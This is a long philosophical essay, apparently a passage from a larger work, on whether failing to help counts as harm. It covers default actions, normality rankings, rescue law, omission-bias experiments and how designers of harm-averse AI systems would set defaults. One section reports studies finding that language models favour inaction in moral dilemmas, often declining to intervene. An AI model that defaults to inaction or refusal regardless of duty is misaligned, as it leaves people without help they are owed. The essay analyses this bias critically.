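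What a person had before is the easiest of the four sources to observe, and it works well for thefts. With a rescue, we have to say how long before. The visitor was fine on the sand but already drowning by the time the lifeguard could act. The stranger's patient was also healthy before the disease, so if we go back far enough, this source implies that the stranger did harm.

### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

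Halpern, who helped develop the default-utility definition, has also studied how norms affect judgments about causes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) adds to a causal model a ranking of possible worlds from more to less normal, where a world assigns a value to every variable. "Normal" can mean statistically typical or in line with a norm. The norms can be moral rules, institutional policies or standards of proper functioning for machines and organisms. For example, a smoke alarm that fails to sound during a fire violates a norm even though it has no duties.

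The ranking restricts what can count as a cause. An omission can count as a cause of an outcome only if there is a world, at least as normal as the actual one, in which the agent acted and the outcome was different. In a graded version, the more normal that world is, the better a candidate the omission is for a cause.

To apply this to the beach, let L = 1 if the lifeguard goes in, S = 1 if the sunbather does, and Y = 1 if the visitor lives. Since one rescuer is enough,

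Y = max(L, S).

In the actual world, all three variables are 0. We test the lifeguard's omission with the world in which L = 1 and S = 0, and the sunbather's with the world in which L = 0 and S = 1. The answers depend on how we rank these worlds against the actual one:

| How we rank the worlds | Lifeguard's omission is a cause | Sunbather's omission is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency | No | No |
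| By the contract | Yes | Yes |
| Lifeguard by the contract, sunbather by frequency | Yes | No |

If we rank worlds by frequency, a rescue by either the lifeguard or the sunbather is less normal than nobody doing anything, so neither omission caused the death. If we rank them by the contract, the lifeguard's rescue is more normal than what actually happened, so the lifeguard's omission is a cause. But the sunbather's omission is a cause too, because the world where the sunbather makes the rescue is as normal as the actual one. The sunbather's rescue breaks no rule, and the lifeguard still neglects the contract. The graded version does rank the sunbather's omission below the lifeguard's. Only the mixed ranking gives the ordinary verdict that the lifeguard's omission caused the death and the sunbather's did not.

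This is a good argument for allowing both senses of "normal", but it also means that whoever builds the model has to decide which sense applies to whom. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) objects that Halpern and Hitchcock use a single ranking for both senses despite stressing the difference between them. It proposes using probabilities for what is typical and separate norms for what is required. In the beach example, we could then record that lifeguards help in 10% of emergencies but must help in all of them. That would be safer for an automated system, because records of past behaviour contain the frequencies but not necessarily the duties. For example, a program that learned what care is normal from a negligent ward's records would treat neglect as the default.

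Norms can also depend on what other people do. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern discusses a story in which someone poisons a drink only because an assistant has already added the antidote. He represents this with a conditional statement that the poisoner does not normally add poison if there is no antidote. Other philosophers had assumed that each variable has one normal setting. Conditional norms suit rescues better than a single setting does, since sunbathers may normally leave a swimmer to the lifeguard but go in themselves if there is no lifeguard. A sunbather's omission could then be a cause of the swimmer's death on an unguarded beach but not on a guarded one.

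A normality ranking could also repair the default-utility definition in cases with several agents. With the mixed ranking, H2 (the condition that the agent's conduct caused the worse outcome) would hold only for the lifeguard. In another case, Alice keeps a golf club that would have deterred a robber, Eve, if Alice had given it away. The ranking could exclude Alice's choice as a cause, because giving away a golf club is unusual and nobody required her to do it, while Eve's robbery would still count as one. This repair requires a second choice of norm, this time within the definition of causation.

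### The sunbather in different legal systems

Legal systems disagree about whether the sunbather must help the visitor. Under the general rule of the common law, the sunbather may watch the visitor drown. Section 314 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* says that realising someone needs help does not by itself create a duty to give it. The exceptions include people who created the danger, people who have taken charge of someone helpless, and people in a special relationship with the person at risk, such as a carrier with a passenger or an innkeeper with a guest. Therapists also have a duty to protect a patient's intended victim, and lifeguards normally owe a duty to swimmers because they have undertaken to protect them.

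A few American states have changed the rule by statute. Vermont requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, with a maximum fine of $100 for failing to do so. The duty applies only if they can help without danger to themselves or interference with important duties to others, and if nobody else is already helping.

In France and Germany, failing to help someone in danger can be a crime. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code applies to anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril when they could have done so, personally or by calling for help, without risk to themselves or others. The maximum penalty is normally five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code applies to people who don't help in an accident, common danger or emergency, although help is necessary and can reasonably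 be expected of them. Help can be expected especially if they could give it without substantial danger to themselves and without violating other important duties. The maximum is one year in prison.

If legal duties set the default action, the sunbather does no harm under the general common law rule but does harm of 1 in Vermont, France and Germany, even though the drowning is the same in each place. Someone could accept this on the ground that swimmers in France have a claim on bystanders that swimmers in most of the United States lack.

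But the French and German offences do not hold the sunbather responsible for the death. The outcome is not part of either offence, so a person who walks away can be guilty even if someone else then saves the swimmer. German law attributes the death under a separate rule, section 13 of the Criminal Code. Under that section, failing to prevent a result can count as bringing it about only if the person was legally responsible for ensuring that it did not occur. The lifeguard has that responsibility and could be charged with homicide by omission, while the sunbather could be charged only with failing to assist.

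So a duty to act is not enough to make rescue the default, at least if the harm verdict should match the law's view of who is responsible for the death. In Germany, a programmer who treated every legal duty as a default action would assign the sunbather and the lifeguard the same harm of 1. Using only the duties that section 13 covers would give them different harm values, but the default would then depend on a prior legal judgment about who must answer for the outcome.

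American courts have also considered the excuse that everyone else was equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, and few other tug owners supplied them. A federal appeals court still held the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can fall behind and courts must ultimately decide what precautions the law requires. By this reasoning, the lifeguards' habits would not excuse the one who stayed in the chair. Courts have traditionally given custom more weight in medical malpractice cases, judging doctors by what their profession accepts.

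### Whether people judge the omission or the duty

People judge the lifeguard and the sunbather differently even though neither acted, so they must be reacting to more than the absence of an action. Psychologists have tested this mostly with questions about causes. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, asked 65 people about a machine that broke down because nobody had oiled it. In both versions of the story, Janet was supposed to oil it. When Kate was supposed to do it if Janet forgot, 92% agreed that Kate's omission caused the breakdown. When nobody expected Kate to do it, only 21% agreed. About 95% said that Janet's omission was a cause in both versions. Kate did nothing in either version, so the difference must come from what people expected of her.

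Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. In an invented ball game, a player called Zach did not tell a teammate where an opponent was standing, and the opponent put the teammate out. Half of the 58 participants read that the rules allowed players to talk to each other, and half read that the rules forbade it. In the first group, 72% said Zach's silence was a cause, compared with 24% in the second. But a ban on talking also means that Zach could not legitimately warn his teammate, so the result may reflect his options as much as his duties.

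Henne and colleagues also used a memory test, which makes it harder for participants to guess what answer the experimenters want. They had 136 people read that Kate's not putting oil into the machine "allowed" it to break down, and later asked them to fill in the missing verb. When Kate was the backup, and so had a duty to add the oil, 71% wrongly remembered a form of "cause". Even when she had no such duty, 48% did.

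"Supposed to" can refer to a duty or a prediction, so the wording doesn't show which one people were judging by. An older experiment by Knobe and Fraser, described by Henne and colleagues, is closer to the case of the negligent beach. A university department lets administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but forbids professors to do so. In practice, both groups usually take them. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left to write down an important message. Participants overwhelmingly named the professor as the cause, even though professors habitually broke the rule. This suggests that people would also judge the lifeguard by the contract, although the experiment involved an act rather than an omission and the stakes were much lower than a drowning.

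Some psychologists think these answers express blame, and that people describe the causes in a way that fits their wish to hold the professor responsible. Even violations of irrelevant or silly rules seem to affect causal judgments, which is easier to explain as blame than as insight into causes. If the answers do express blame, the experiments are still good evidence about how people use the word "cause", but they give less support to a definition that needs causation to be settled before anyone assigns responsibility.

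In some languages, expectation may decide whether something counts as an omission at all. Willemsen (2018), in *Omissions and expectations*, reports four experiments on how people think about things that did not happen. If a friend agrees to meet you at a café and doesn't come, speakers of languages such as German, French, Italian and Polish call that an omission. They don't use the word for everyone else who stayed away, whose absence is a "mere nothing". English philosophers use "omission" for both. In the everyday usage of those other languages, a sunbather who doesn't rescue a visitor may not even have omitted to do so. But an expectation need not involve a duty, since we can expect a guest merely because his wife told us he was coming.

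Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) found that people judge harm through action to be morally worse than the same harm through inaction, and a preregistered replication with 313 participants found the same pattern. Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, argue that such studies compared acts and omissions that broke rules of different strength. When they made the rules equivalent, the difference disappeared, even if the agent foresaw and intended the bad outcome. This fits the results for Kate. People may still see a causal difference between acting and refraining. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, studied judgments of causation rather than moral wrongness, and again found that people judge actions to be more causal than inactions. They explain that people more readily imagine an action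 not having happened than an inaction being replaced by an action.

### Doing nothing and keeping things as they are

Doing nothing usually leaves things as they were, so a preference for inaction looks like a preference for the status quo. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) separated the two preferences by describing changes that would happen unless someone acted to stop them.

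In the first experiment, 20 students ranked how bad people would feel after a poor decision. In one story, Frank's investment manager asks whether he objects to switching his shares to another company. He doesn't object, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had kept them. Henry gets the same question, objects, keeps his shares and also ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had chosen differently. Frank's situation changed because he did nothing, while Henry acted to keep his as it was. Across five such stories, 14 students mostly thought the person in Henry's position would feel worse, and 4 mostly thought the opposite.

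The second experiment asked 50 people to choose between options such as two insurance policies. Ritov and Baron separately varied which option people already had and which they would get by doing nothing. When people switched their choice because a different option required action, they switched towards inaction 72% of the time. When they switched because a different option was the current one, they switched towards the current option 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. In the third experiment, 25 people learned they would be moved to another option unless they objected. They accepted a move away from the option they had previously preferred in 27% of cases, but objected to a move towards it in only 10%.

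Ritov and Baron suggest that people treat omissions as the norm and compare actions with what would have happened if nobody had done anything, which makes doing nothing the default action. This counts against the idea that people use what they had before as their point of comparison. But the samples were small, and nobody in the stories had a duty to rescue anyone. The participants were also predicting regret or choosing for themselves, not judging whether one person had harmed another.

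Duty seems to affect whether people prefer to act. Ritov and Baron mention their earlier work, in which people preferred action to inaction when they saw the decision-maker as responsible for those affected. Without such a cue, people may prefer inaction even when it leads to more deaths. In another of their studies, many people would not vaccinate a child against a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 if the vaccine killed 5 in 10,000. A harm-averse agent whose default is not to vaccinate would also refuse if its λ were above 1, assuming the vaccine prevents all deaths from the disease.

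Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, again varied the status quo separately from which option required action. People always judged an act that led to the worse of two outcomes as worse than an omission that did, but the gap shrank or reversed when the act and omission led to the better outcome. Many studies have replicated the finding that people expect more regret after actions than after omissions. More recent experiments on regret, including a preregistered one with 403 participants, have separated a person's past behaviour, other people's expectations and social norms, and each had its own effect. So even if people use the word "normal" for all of these, one number in a model may not capture how people respond to them.

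### Inaction in language models

Language models show a similar preference for inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that the models they tested favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did (285 Americans in the first study). Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, note that this evidence came from only 13 paired dilemmas, and extend the method to 218 pairs. In one version of a pair, a friend will put down a badly injured deer if you ask; in the other, the friend will do so unless you object. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Eight models, mostly small or older ones, answered "no" both times in between 6% and 55% of the pairs. In each of three model families, the larger model did so less often; for Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% to 11%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash,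 which had the lowest rate, showed the opposite inconsistency in 23% of the pairs, choosing to intervene both times. Lee and colleagues also selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, which raised the average rate to about 30%, from 17% in a random sample of all their dilemmas. Since inaction was always the answer "no", the test can't fully separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying no, which Cheung and colleagues had found in most of their models.

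The deer pairs change what will happen if the agent does nothing, but not what anyone owes the deer or the friend, so they can't show whether a model would judge a lifeguard differently from a sunbather. A suitable test would keep the drowning the same, vary the contract and the lifeguards' habits independently, and ask who harmed the visitor.

A bias towards inaction also isn't evidence that doing nothing is the right default. People and models show the bias even in cases where inaction leads to opposite results, so it can't depend on which result is better for the person affected. It might reflect a principle against interfering, and someone with that principle could consistently leave both the deer and the friend alone. But the principle would need its own defence, and how often people or models follow it doesn't provide one, just as the lifeguards' habits don't show what they owe to swimmers.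 A designer who asks a language model to choose a default should therefore check that the model's answer changes when the duty changes and stays the same when only the wording changes.

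## Whether the default contains a judgment about doing and allowing

If a harm verdict should change when someone's duties change, the calculation has to include those duties. The causal equations and the utilities can't account for them, because both can stay the same when the duties change.

As Beckers and colleagues recognise, the golf clubs and the unpaid tip show that something else is needed. We can set out the argument in four steps:

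- The two cases have the same causal model, the same actual values and the same utilities.
- Batman harmed the American waiter but did not harm Robin.
- A rule that uses only the model, the values and the utilities gives the same verdict whenever these are the same.
- So no rule of that kind gives the right verdict in both cases.

The third step is true of any rule, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must say either that the two models should differ or that the two verdicts should be the same.

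Some philosophers have reached a similar conclusion without causal models. They argue that even if we knew, for every possible event, how well off each person would be if it happened and if it did not, we could not always tell whether an event harmed or benefited someone. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg published an argument against the counterfactual comparative account in 2021. If the general claim is right, changing how the account combines these facts would not rescue it.

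### Adding detail to the model

A model with two variables may leave out what distinguishes the cases. Purves (2019), in *Harming as making worse off*, counts an event as harming a person only if it makes them have the level of well-being they end up with, rather than merely allowing it. Batman merely allows Robin to go without clubs, so Batman does not harm him. Purves claims that rival accounts can separate harming from failing to benefit only by relying on the same distinction. He infers that anyone who thinks harming is morally worse than failing to benefit must accept a real difference between making something happen and allowing it.

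To build this into a model, we need to know what counts as doing harm. For Philippa Foot, people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep it going. They allow harm when they don't stop the sequence, or when they remove an obstacle that was holding it back. A model with time steps and separate variables for threats and obstacles could represent this. In such a model, the patient's disease would already be under way before either the doctor or the stranger reached the bedside, so both would count as having allowed the death.

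Fiona Woollard, whose account Purves draws on, also asks whether the relevant fact about someone's behaviour is positive. Roughly, a fact is positive if most of the ways the person could have moved would not have made it true. Giving an injection is positive, because few movements amount to giving one, while not giving it is negative. This test also puts the doctor and the stranger in the same group.

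Another part of Woollard's account can distinguish between people who make the same movements. She considers someone who drives away a car that was shielding a victim from a threat, and her verdict depends partly on who owns the car. In a similar pair of cases from Purves, the Joker takes golf clubs from Robin's porch, and Batman takes them from his own doorstep back to his garage. Robin ends up without clubs both times, but only the Joker seems to harm him.

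However, belonging is hard to treat as a plain fact. Woollard says that it is weaker than ownership, since a flat can belong to a tenant who doesn't own it. Purves needs to explain how people who take their own lives while briefly depressed harm themselves, when they seem to remove only what belongs to them. He suggests that their bodies do not belong to them at the time, though he admits that this is controversial. His suggestion looks like a judgment about when others may intervene.

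We could still add such facts to the model. Let D = 1 if the person at the bedside is the patient's doctor, and D = 0 if not. The two stories now differ in the value of D, so the first step of the argument no longer holds. But the equation for survival is still Y = A. D may affect whether the person gives the drug, but it makes no difference to what happens if they don't. The same is true of a variable for the colour of the person's coat. The equations don't explain why being a doctor should change the verdict when wearing a green coat should not. We would need a rule to distinguish the two, and that rule would itself be a default.

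Johansson and Risberg face the same difficulty in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, where they analyse harm as a negative influence on well-being. To apply their analysis to medical care, we first have to decide whether withholding a drug influences the patient's well-being or leaves it alone.

### Accepting that failing to benefit is harming

One could instead deny that the verdicts differ. Feit (2017), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, argues that cases like Robin's are cases of preventive harm and that we can explain away the impression that they are harmless. (Feit also disputes the argument by Carlson and colleagues, partly because he thinks it relies on doubtful claims about how the past would have differed. They reply that his objections fail.)

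Hanna supports the same verdict, that Batman harms Robin, with an argument about the Joker, who talked Batman out of giving the gift. The Joker seems to harm Robin by keeping a benefit from him, just as a thief harms a dying patient by stealing medicine on its way to them. But the Joker affects Robin only by changing Batman's mind. Hanna concludes that if the Joker harms Robin, Batman does too. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong or badly motivated.

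The argument is hard to fault if harm depends only on the effect on Robin. Someone who thinks harm also depends on who owns the clubs can reply that Batman was free to keep them, whereas the Joker was interfering with someone else's gift. Hanna accepts that ownership affects what each of them should do, but not whether they did harm. If Batman had been about to give Robin a fortune and changed his mind, Hanna would say that Batman did a large harm, but would still deny that he had a strong reason to go ahead with the gift.

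That is a consistent position, but it makes harm less useful as a guide to action. A more extreme version shows why. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, discusses an account on which an action harms someone whenever another available action would have left them better off. Suppose that outcomes are certain, that u* is the best utility available, and that the harm of an action a is u* − u(a). An agent with harm aversion λ then gives the action a score of

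u(a) − λ(u* − u(a)) = (1 + λ)u(a) − λu*.

The last term is the same for every action, so the agent ranks actions by their utility, however much extra weight λ gives to harm.

Feit and Hanna do not go that far. On the counterfactual comparative account, Batman harms Robin only if Robin would have got the clubs had Batman not changed his mind. Klocksiem had already used this condition to defend the account in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). In his example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. The change of mind suggests that Archie was never very likely to give the hat away, so Jughead might well have gone without it even if Archie had not decided to keep it. Hanna agrees if Archie is selfish, but not if he kept the hat only because a fashion critic had mocked it. In that case, Archie would probably have given Jughead the hat otherwise,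 and so he harmed him.

This makes the verdict depend on how close the agent came to helping, which gives odd results. A doctor who was about to give the drug but let a colleague talk him out of it harmed the patient, but a doctor who never considered treating anyone may not have, because it is less clear that the patient would otherwise have got the drug.

Klocksiem distinguishes harm from responsibility for it in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*. Using this distinction, we could say that the patient suffers the same harm in both stories, but only the doctor is responsible. Unruh similarly distinguishes suffering harm from harming someone. According to *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, people suffer harm if they have negative well-being or are worse off than before, whether or not anyone harmed them. These distinctions describe both cases neatly,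 but the principles we use to hold the doctor responsible and not the stranger must include the same information about duties that a default would have contained.

### Leaving the comparison to context

Alastair Norcross holds that the context of a conversation determines which alternative we compare an action with. People usually have treatment in mind when they discuss a doctor but not when they discuss a passer-by, so it can be true to say that the doctor harmed the patient and the passer-by did not. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott (2015) makes the comparison part of the analysis, so that an act causes harm only in contrast with some alternative. Richens and colleagues combine the two ideas by requiring an explicit default but expecting the context to suggest it.

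Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* tests the appeal to context with a version of one of Norcross's cases. A coach chokes a philosopher who has annoyed him. If the coach had not taken an anger management course, he would have dismembered the philosopher instead. Anyone hearing this story has just been told about the dismemberment, so context should favour comparing the choking with it. That comparison would make the choking harmless, but it still seems harmful. Norcross could reply that dismemberment is not an appropriate alternative, but he would then need to explain what makes an alternative appropriate, and Immerman quotes him declining to do so in detail.

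Immerman also objects that what we ought to do can hardly depend on how people happen to be talking. Norcross can partly accept this. According to Carlson, Norcross thinks facts about harm are just facts about which outcomes are better than others, so a consequentialist can take account of them without using the concept of harm. Carlson argues that neither context nor explicit contrasts solve the problems of the counterfactual comparative account. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends that account against Norcross and holds that in many cases it is a perfectly secure fact that an act harms someone.

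Machines raise a more practical difficulty, because their designers have to choose the comparison in advance. When people judge a doctor afterwards, their conversation may settle which comparison they mean. A program deciding whether to warn someone has to calculate the harm before any such conversation.

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme (2024) lets the situation determine what an act is compared with. On this account, situations raise prudential questions, and only some of the available acts are directly relevant to them. This could stop people from changing a verdict by rephrasing the question. But a prudential question is normally about what is good for someone, and the drug would help the stranger's patient exactly as much as the doctor's. If nothing else determines which acts are relevant, the account should give the same verdict on both omissions.

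### Using one comparison for every case

Immerman proposes that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. On this account, the coach harmed the philosopher and Batman did not harm Robin. The proposal also handles the case of a person who comforts a sad friend with kind words but would otherwise have bought her a meal, which would have cheered her up even more. The counterfactual comparative account implies that the kind words harmed her. Immerman's account implies that they did not, because they left her better off than silence would have.

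The doctor who withholds the drug does no harm by this rule either. Immerman similarly holds that a man who adopts a dog and neglects it fails to benefit the dog rather than harming it. He adds that neglect can still be very bad, partly because the owner has usually taken on an obligation. So he can condemn the doctor as strongly as anyone for failing in a duty, without claiming that the doctor did harm.

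A default of doing nothing comes close to building the distinction between doing and allowing into the definition of harm. If things turn out for someone just as they would have without the agent, the agent has at most allowed it. But the default doesn't match the distinction exactly. Immerman describes a park ranger who moves a dead tree off a path. Later a boulder rolls down the path and injures someone. He says that the ranger enabled the injury but did not do the harming. Yet if the tree would have stopped the boulder, the victim is worse off than if the ranger had done nothing, which is harm by his definition. To reach his verdict, he needs the distinction between doing and enabling as well as the default.

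The past could also serve as a fixed comparison. Zhou (2024) holds in *What it means for an event to harm* that an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. Robin had no clubs before and has none afterwards, so on this view Batman did not harm him. But the American waiter had no tip before either, so the view also implies that withholding his tip did not harm him.

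In both stories, the dying patient ends up worse off than before, so the verdict depends on whether withholding the drug caused the death. Zhou relies on common-sense judgments about causes rather than a particular theory of causation. The experiments with Janet and Kate showed that those judgments are sensitive to what people were supposed to do, so the verdict may still depend on duties.

### Doing without harm

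Since every proposal has problems, Bradley's advice to leave harm out of moral theory has some appeal. A designer could follow it by recording losses and duties separately. Both the doctor's record and the stranger's would show a loss of 1, but only the doctor's would show a breach of duty. These records contain everything the two different harm verdicts were meant to convey, and they are easier to check. But the designer still needs the list of duties, so giving up the word "harm" does not reduce the moral information required.

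It also has a drawback. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, observes that avoiding, preventing and relieving harm seem to matter more than providing comparable or even greater benefits. Anyone who agrees has to say which losses matter more, and will need something very like a notion of harm to do so.

The table below applies these views to the doctor, the bystander and an assistant that says nothing about a scam. It assumes that each would otherwise have helped and that the user would have acted on a warning. Most of the verdicts are for cases that the views' authors do not discuss.

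| View | Doctor | Bystander | Silent assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off than otherwise (Feit, Hanna) | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| The same, with responsibility separate (Klocksiem) | Harm, responsibility settled separately | Harm, responsibility settled separately | Harm, responsibility settled separately |
| Made worse off (Purves) | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Worse off than if the agent did nothing (Immerman) | No harm | No harm | No harm |
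| Worse off than before (Zhou) | Harm if the omission is a cause | Harm if the omission is a cause | Harm if the omission is a cause |
| Alternative set by conversation (Norcross) | Depends on context | Depends on context | Depends on context |
| Default action (Richens and colleagues) | Harm | No harm | Harm if warning is the default |
| Default utility (Beckers and colleagues) | Harm | No harm | Harm if the user can expect to be safe |

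Only the last two views directly give the ordinary verdicts on both the doctor and the bystander, and they do so because someone has chosen a different default for each case. The views with a fixed comparison treat the two cases alike. The remaining views can separate them only by using a theory of causation, a theory of responsibility or the context of a conversation.

### Whether the reasoning is circular

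Richens and colleagues say that their defaults in the golf clubs case rely on the judgment that Alice has no ethical obligation to give Bob the clubs, but that the clerk in the golf shop does. Beckers and colleagues set Robin's default by asking what he is "entitled to expect".

This reasoning could be called circular. The doctor harmed the patient because giving the drug was the default, and it was the default because doctors have a duty to give it. If they have that duty because withholding the drug would harm patients, then the explanation already assumes that withholding it is a harm.

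Some duties escape the charge of circularity. The clerk owes Bob the clubs because Bob has paid for them, and we can explain that without mentioning harm. If we then add that keeping the clubs harmed Bob by 1, we learn how much worse off the breach left him. The reasoning is circular only when a duty rests on the harm that breaking it would do. The duty to rescue someone at little sacrifice to oneself is an obvious example.

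Harmful acts rarely raise the problem. When Eve robs Bob, we can take her doing nothing as the default without assuming a duty against robbery. Bob would have been 0.3 better off if she had done nothing, and we can use that harm to explain why she should not have robbed him. We can't do the same for an omission, because doing nothing is the conduct we are judging. If it is also the default, the harm is 0. Any other default needs a reason, and the most natural reason is that the agent ought to have acted.

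This circularity could cause confusion in court. Richens and colleagues note that a negligence claim requires proof of significant harm. It also requires a duty of care and a breach of that duty. If the duty was used to set the default, a finding of harm presupposes the duty, so the claimant has not established harm independently. A court would do better to ask what the claimant lost compared with a stated alternative, and to decide separately whether the defendant owed that alternative.

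Bradley, as Hanna reports, objects to accounts that equate harm with wrongdoing, because earthquakes harm people and so does justified force in self-defence. The two formal definitions avoid this objection. Richens and colleagues say that their definition extends easily to natural events, and the obvious default for an earthquake, that it does not happen, does not depend on anyone's duties. A doctor can also harm a patient by giving treatment 2 even when it is the right choice. Moral judgment enters these definitions mainly when someone could have helped and did not.

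### The baseline as an ordinary input

The best defence of defaults is Richens and colleagues' comparison with clinical trials. Measuring a treatment effect also requires a baseline, and nobody concludes that the effect is a moral judgment.

This is right about harm relative to a named default. The doctor's omission left the patient worse off by 1 compared with giving the drug, and no worse off compared with not giving it. Both statements are just as true of the stranger. Someone who thinks that nobody has a duty to rescue could accept all four statements.

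Relative figures of this kind can also help to justify duties without circular reasoning. A hospital can require its doctors to give the drug because withholding it leaves patients worse off by 1 than giving it. But the figure is the same for the doctor and the stranger, so it can't explain why only the doctor has this duty. We have to explain that by something else, such as the doctor's training or pay, or the patient's reliance on the doctor.

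A default is also useful for a reason unrelated to duty, as a case from Carlson shows. You can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200, but you are not good enough to hit the ring at will. Hitting board 2 wins $100, and a complete miss wins nothing. Suppose that if you hit board 1, you would otherwise have hit the ring, and that if you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed. The counterfactual comparative account then implies that hitting board 1 harms you and hitting board 2 benefits you, even though you have no reason to prefer board 2.

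The problem comes from comparing each throw with a different alternative. Comparing every throw with the same default removes it, at least when outcomes are certain. An action that benefits you compared with the default has a higher utility than the default, and an action that doesn't benefit you has a utility no higher than the default's, so the first action must be better than the second. If the default is not to throw, for example, hitting board 1 benefits you by $1,000 and hitting board 2 by $100. The proof works for any default, even an absurd one, so it gives us a reason to have a default but doesn't help us choose one.

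The comparison with treatment effects is less convincing when an agent has to act on the figure. Immerman points out that giving a needy person $100 is harmful compared with giving $200, and that a gruesome murder is beneficial compared with a more gruesome one. People reading a report can see both comparisons and ignore the silly one. An agent that subtracts λ times the harm from an action's score has to use one comparison, and a different one may change what it does to someone. The person who chose the default has therefore decided which losses deserve extra weight, even if they thought of it as a technical setting.

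### How much a designer must supply

For a single case, the designer needs to supply very little. A default action is one item from the list of options. With a default utility, whether there was harm depends only on where the default falls among the possible outcomes. Betty could drown, survive with a broken arm or survive unhurt, so only three positions matter. For the golf clubs or the tip, the designer only needs to say whether the other person could expect the gift.

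Both formal definitions let the default vary with the context, so the designer has to supply a function that gives the default for each context. How hard this is depends on what the machine does, and it gets harder as the range of cases grows.

A program that recommends doses of one drug can use a constant default, such as a dose of zero. For a program that treats patients in one hospital, the clinical guidelines provide most of the default. The people who wrote them have already argued about what doctors owe patients, so the designer can adopt the guidelines, with their faults, without having a theory of rescue.

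A general-purpose assistant has no such document. In one afternoon it may help the same person with a rash, a pension and a quarrel with a neighbour, who never agreed to deal with it. For each problem, the default has to specify whether the assistant is in the position of a doctor, a clerk, a friend or a passer-by. OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs disagree on this point when they argue over whether the company is like a therapist. If a designer distinguished 10 such positions and 50 kinds of need, a complete list would have 500 entries and would still omit any need that nobody had foreseen. A rule that covered unforeseen needs would amount to a general theory of what is owed to whom. A designer who had that theory would already have answered most of the moral questions, and the harm calculation would add only the amounts.

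However, the designer doesn't always have to choose a default. Suppose a program must either withhold treatment or give treatment 1. Whether the default is no treatment, treatment 1 or treatment 2, giving treatment 1 never does more harm than withholding treatment, and it saves more patients. A harm-averse program therefore chooses treatment 1 under all three defaults and any random mixture of them, so the designer doesn't first have to decide whether the program is more like a doctor or a bystander.

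A designer could therefore calculate the scores under every plausible default and choose a default only where they lead to different decisions. This would still happen in some important cases, such as when treatment 2 is the only one available and λ is above 3, or when the assistant might warn about a scam and λ is above 0.75. The program could then ask a person which default applies, but the patient or user would go without help until someone answered.
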